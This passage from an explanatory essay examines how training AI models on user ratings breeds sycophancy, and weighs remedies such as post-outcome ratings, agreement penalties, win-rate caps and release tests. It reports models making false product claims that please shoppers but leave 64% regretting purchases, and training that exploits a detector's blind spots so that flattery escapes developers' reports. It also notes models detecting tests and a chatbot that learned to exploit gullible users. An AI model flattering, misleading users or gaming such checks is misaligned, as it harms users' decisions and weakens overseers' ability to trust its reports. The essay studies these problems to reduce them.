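As training on immediate ratings continued, the simulated shoppers became more satisfied while their purchases got worse. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two finished models. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to rely on the chatbot for product information. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers found out whether the product was suitable. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

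| | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $800 when a suitable product was available for $600 scored 0.75. By this measure, people using the model trained on immediate ratings would have been better off on average buying nothing, though their first ratings didn't reflect this.

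This is good evidence that the timing of a rating can matter a lot. It is weaker evidence about flattery, because the main fault was false claims about products. The original model scored 0.685 on a separate benchmark where higher scores mean more sycophancy. It scored 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training with simulated outcomes, both small changes.

Shopping also has unusually clear outcomes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may arrive late and depend on many things besides the advice. If the kayak business fails, the cause could be the closed season, a wet summer or a rival with better boats. By the time the user knows the outcome, her rating may be out of date. The choices Meta's annotators made in live chats went out of date within about a month.

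A company could instead look for regret in later conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes instructions for a model that searches real chats for it. A case counts only if the user has already acted, regrets it, and connects the action to the AI's guidance. A remark such as "why do I keep doing this" isn't enough. These rules avoid blaming the assistant for every bad decision a user mentions, but they miss users who blame themselves or never come back.

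Developers could also discard reactions that reveal little about the advice. The system in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) has a model decide whether a user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result, then score only the reactions that are. This should remove some of the thanks and goodnights that misled Meta's models. It wouldn't have helped with the kayak plan, because the user clearly approved of the plan but had incomplete information.

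### Choosing what to keep

Meta capped each AI character at 3% of the conversations the company selected, however popular the character was. In an earlier example, a persona whose replies were flattering 60% of the time supplied a fifth of the data and raised the overall rate of flattery from 30% to 36%. Under Meta's cap, the rate would be 30.9%. But the cap applies to each character separately, so seven equally flattering characters could still supply 21% of the data. The cap also wouldn't have affected the Nerdy persona, which produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies.

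Meta also tracked surface features of replies, such as length, number of emojis and phrases like "I feel like". Nie and colleagues compared how often each feature appeared in preferred and rejected replies, and checked the model's own replies after each stage of training. They also dropped some comparisons in which the two replies differed too much in length or emojis, to keep the reward model from learning to favour these features for their own sake.

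Tracking helped the team notice a sharp rise in emojis in V11 and V12 and reverse it by changing the annotators' guidelines and the training data. A program that removed overused phrases, such as "OMG" and "mind blown", from training examples and prompts cut their frequency in live chats by 60%.

Flattery is much harder to filter than "OMG" or "goblin". A simple search can find those words, but whether "brave and well thought through" is flattery depends on the plan. The filter would have to detect the closed season in the user's notes and work out that it ruins the budget. A filter that removed all praise would also remove deserved praise, which might make the next model too sparing with it. It would still miss a reply that contained no compliments but cheerfully listed five steps for opening the business without mentioning the closed season.

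Changing who gives the ratings may help more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests that bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer the reply that endorses it. ChatGPT's thumbs buttons collect ratings this way. Independent raters should be less attached to a stranger's mistake, though the paper offers this as a conjecture and doesn't test it. Such raters also cost money and know less about what the user needed.

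A company can also keep separate scores for correctness and for how much people like a reply. If it adds the two together, a reply with an error can still win by being liked enough. A stricter rule would first discard any reply that scored well below the best one for correctness, then use liking only to choose among the rest. In the invented example of OpenAI's thumbs signal, the primary score was 0.60 for the candid reply and 0.50 for the flattering one. If the company discarded replies more than 0.05 below the best, the flattering reply would lose no matter how much weight the thumbs had. The rule depends on the primary score being lower when a reply leaves out something it should include. Han and colleagues trained on a weighted mix of rewards in their test with hearts, so their results don't show how well a strict rule would work.

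Reference data can keep a style from disappearing, but someone has to collect it. Wei and colleagues looked for the cheapest way to keep four kinds of picture above 8% of a generator's output. They assigned these pictures a cost of 25 to 30 units each, compared with 1 for a picture of an airplane or a car. Reference data split evenly among all ten kinds worked when it made up 80% of the training data, at a cost of 65,600 units a round. When the reference data was concentrated on the four protected kinds, 33% was enough and the cost fell to about 44,000. An AI company might do the same by paying experts for candid answers about personal plans and taking ordinary recipes from any source, but it would have to know in advance what it wanted to protect.

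The company could also decide how much influence each group of users has. In Falahati and colleagues' model of two conflicting preferences, the share of choices that follow each preference can reflect how many people hold it or be set by policy. In the earlier example, where 62 people in 100 nearly always picked flattery and 38 nearly always picked candour, choices between pairs eventually removed every candid reply. Giving the two groups equal influence would stop that drift without outside data, but the company would be overruling the majority.

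### Limiting the reward for agreement

The simplest limit is a low weight on users' ratings, but no single weight suits every question, as the invented example of OpenAI's thumbs signal illustrated. A company that chose its limit based on maths scores would give ratings far too much weight for personal advice.

Shapira and colleagues worked out a more targeted correction. They first measured the problem using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they then generated several replies and kept the best-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

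Their correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. To keep training from increasing agreement, the smallest sufficient penalty is

penalty = β × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that is negative. Here β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model, m₁ is the average of e^(score/β) over the agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones. If every flattering reply scores 1.5 and every candid one 1.0, the answer is simply the difference, 0.5.

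The average gap can be misleading when scores vary. Suppose β is 0.1 and half of the flattering replies score 2.0 while the other half score 1.0, so the average is still 1.5. Training favours the highest-scoring flattery, so the penalty has to be about 0.93 to offset this. With a penalty of 0.5, a model that was initially equally likely to flatter or be candid would end up giving about 74 flattering replies for every candid one.

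Applying the penalty also requires a program that can recognize agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training may exploit its mistakes. In the earlier example, flattery always scores 1.5 and candour 1.0. If the starting model's replies were 50% candid, 45% obviously flattering and 5% flattering in a way the program misses, then with a penalty of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, the trained model would flatter 94% of the time. Nearly all of that flattery would be the kind the program misses, so very little of it would appear in the developers' reports.

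The researchers proved that their penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model with it. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a simpler penalty reduced sycophancy when developers picked the best of several replies. The researchers' penalty also only keeps agreement at its starting level, which may already be too high.

Meta's limit on win rates is much cruder and doesn't require anyone to define flattery. After V12 disappointed users, the company aimed for each new version to beat the last in about 60% of the reward model's comparisons, and no more than 65%. Nie and colleagues give the limit as 70% elsewhere in their paper.

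A limit of this kind restricts how much a model changes from one version to the next, but not how much it changes in total. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 65% win rate corresponds to a score difference of about 0.62. If eight versions in a row each gained that much on the same scale, the last would beat the starting model 99.3% of the time, even though no version had exceeded the limit.

### Tests that can stop a release

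In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add a test for sycophancy. It also said it would block a release over behaviour problems, including problems with personality, based on its testers' judgment even when A/B tests looked good. It committed to announcing subtle updates and explaining their known limitations.

Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety testing, gave the first results. The company had graded replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies from the main model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

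These are large improvements, and the live figures are useful because a model could do well only on prepared questions. But the card gives only the relative change in live chats, so the reduction could be from 20% of replies to 6% or from 2% to 0.6%. If OpenAI used similar graders for training and testing, some of the measured improvement may come from flattery that the graders don't recognize. Users' reactions still had a role, since the router that chose which GPT-5 model answered each message kept learning from their preferences and from when they switched models.

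OpenAI later widened its tests to cover emotional reliance on ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, an October 2025 update made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 explains that live measurements show how common a problem is, while the company's prepared tests use long, difficult conversations that often include bad replies from earlier models. Such tests are useful against the loop because they can reveal whether a new model continues an old one's habits.

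OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model had better results than its predecessor on emotional reliance for users under 18, and says that no model should encourage people of any age to depend on it exclusively. OpenAI now also requires a model to pass alignment tests before its own staff can use it widely. It introduced this rule alongside other protections against harmful cyber actions, so a model that gives very bad business advice could presumably still pass. The card cautions that not observing failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable, partly because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

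Written rules help only if someone enforces them. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April 2025 update. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also tells the model not to flatter people.

Tests can catch slow drift if companies compare new models with much older ones. Suppose the share of agreeable replies rises from 50% to 51% between one version and the next. Reliably detecting that change would take about 39,000 replies from each version. If the share has reached 89% after many versions, about 20 replies from the newest model and 20 from the original would be enough.

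The older scores have to be comparable with the new ones, however. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI compares several successive chat models in one table but warns against comparing the scores directly with those in earlier system cards, because its graders and test questions change. A company can solve this by keeping its old models and running them through each new test, which takes some computing time.

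### Legal duties

European law regulates training data more directly than it regulates flattery. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can object when a company processes their personal data based on its own "legitimate interests", and they can withdraw consent when the company relies on consent instead. Regulators have applied these rules to AI training. In 2024, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to court, X agreed to stop training Grok on public posts by EU users that it had collected between May and August of that year.

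Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Ordinary flattery would rarely meet all these conditions. A chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to pick out gullible users and encourage their worst impulses, might come closer to meeting them.

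US officials have addressed sycophancy more directly, though with less legal force. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and other companies, asking them to test models for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release and to allow independent audits. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks, but it doesn't limit flattery.

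### Who decides what is good for users?

Any remedy that gives less weight to users' ratings gives more weight to something else, usually the developer's judgment. That judgment can be wrong or self-interested. A company might describe an unpopular cost-cutting change as protection from flattery, or train its assistant to discourage complaints about the company's products. Users' ratings are one of the few ways people outside the company can influence how an assistant behaves.

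People also want warmth for good reasons. Someone who has just lost a parent doesn't need a list of the weak points in her eulogy. GPT-5 flattered people less than GPT-4o did, and some of the users who protested after its release had found the older model comforting. A company that treats every request for kindness as a request for lies will fail those users without making anyone better informed.

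Separating tone from content answers much of this objection. A company could let users choose how warm an assistant sounds while holding every style to the same standard on facts, risks and omissions. Cheng and colleagues' finding that a friendly tone by itself didn't change people's judgment suggests this is reasonable. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm also made them less accurate, so a company would have to test the content of each style.

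*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes that providers offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being, with rewards for outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards their goals. Because the mode would be optional, nobody would have to accept the developer's idea of what is good for them. However, the people who most enjoy flattery may be the least likely to choose this mode, and their ratings would continue to influence the ordinary one.

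Privacy limits several of the remedies. To find out whether a persona or a memory led to bad advice, an auditor may need the settings, the memory, the conversation and what happened afterwards, all of which could be extremely personal. Anthropic unlinks feedback from users' IDs before using it, which protects users but would make it hard to connect a later regret with an earlier thumbs-up. As a compromise, the app could show a user her old conversation, ask her to rate it again, and let her choose whether to send the new rating. The company then wouldn't need to track her across chats.

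### What companies have tried on real users

The evidence for these remedies ranges from live products to proofs.

| Remedy | Where people have tested or used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding replies for low sycophancy | ChatGPT, starting with GPT-5 | 69% to 75% fewer sycophantic replies in early live tests |
| Removing overused phrases | Meta's AI characters | 60% fewer in live chats |
| Caps on characters and limits on win rates | Meta's AI characters | In use, but with no separate measure of their effect on flattery |
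| Rating after the outcome | A shopping study with 200 people and a small model | Regret rate of 23% instead of 64% |
| Reference data | Small image and text generators | Preserved variety when there was enough of it |
| Smallest sufficient penalty for agreement | Mathematical proof | No trained model yet |
| Independent raters to reduce agreement | Conjecture | No direct test yet |

There is partial evidence for labeling training data by persona and memory. Researchers have shown in small experiments that instructions attached to training examples can limit how far some habits spread, but they haven't shown that labels would stop flattery from spreading in a commercial assistant. Companies already assign users to different models at random, but usually to decide which model to release rather than to correct the ratings they train on.

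OpenAI's figures are the only ones in the table that measure flattery in a deployed assistant before and after a remedy. They compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, which differ in many other ways, so the sycophancy reward may not account for all of the improvement.
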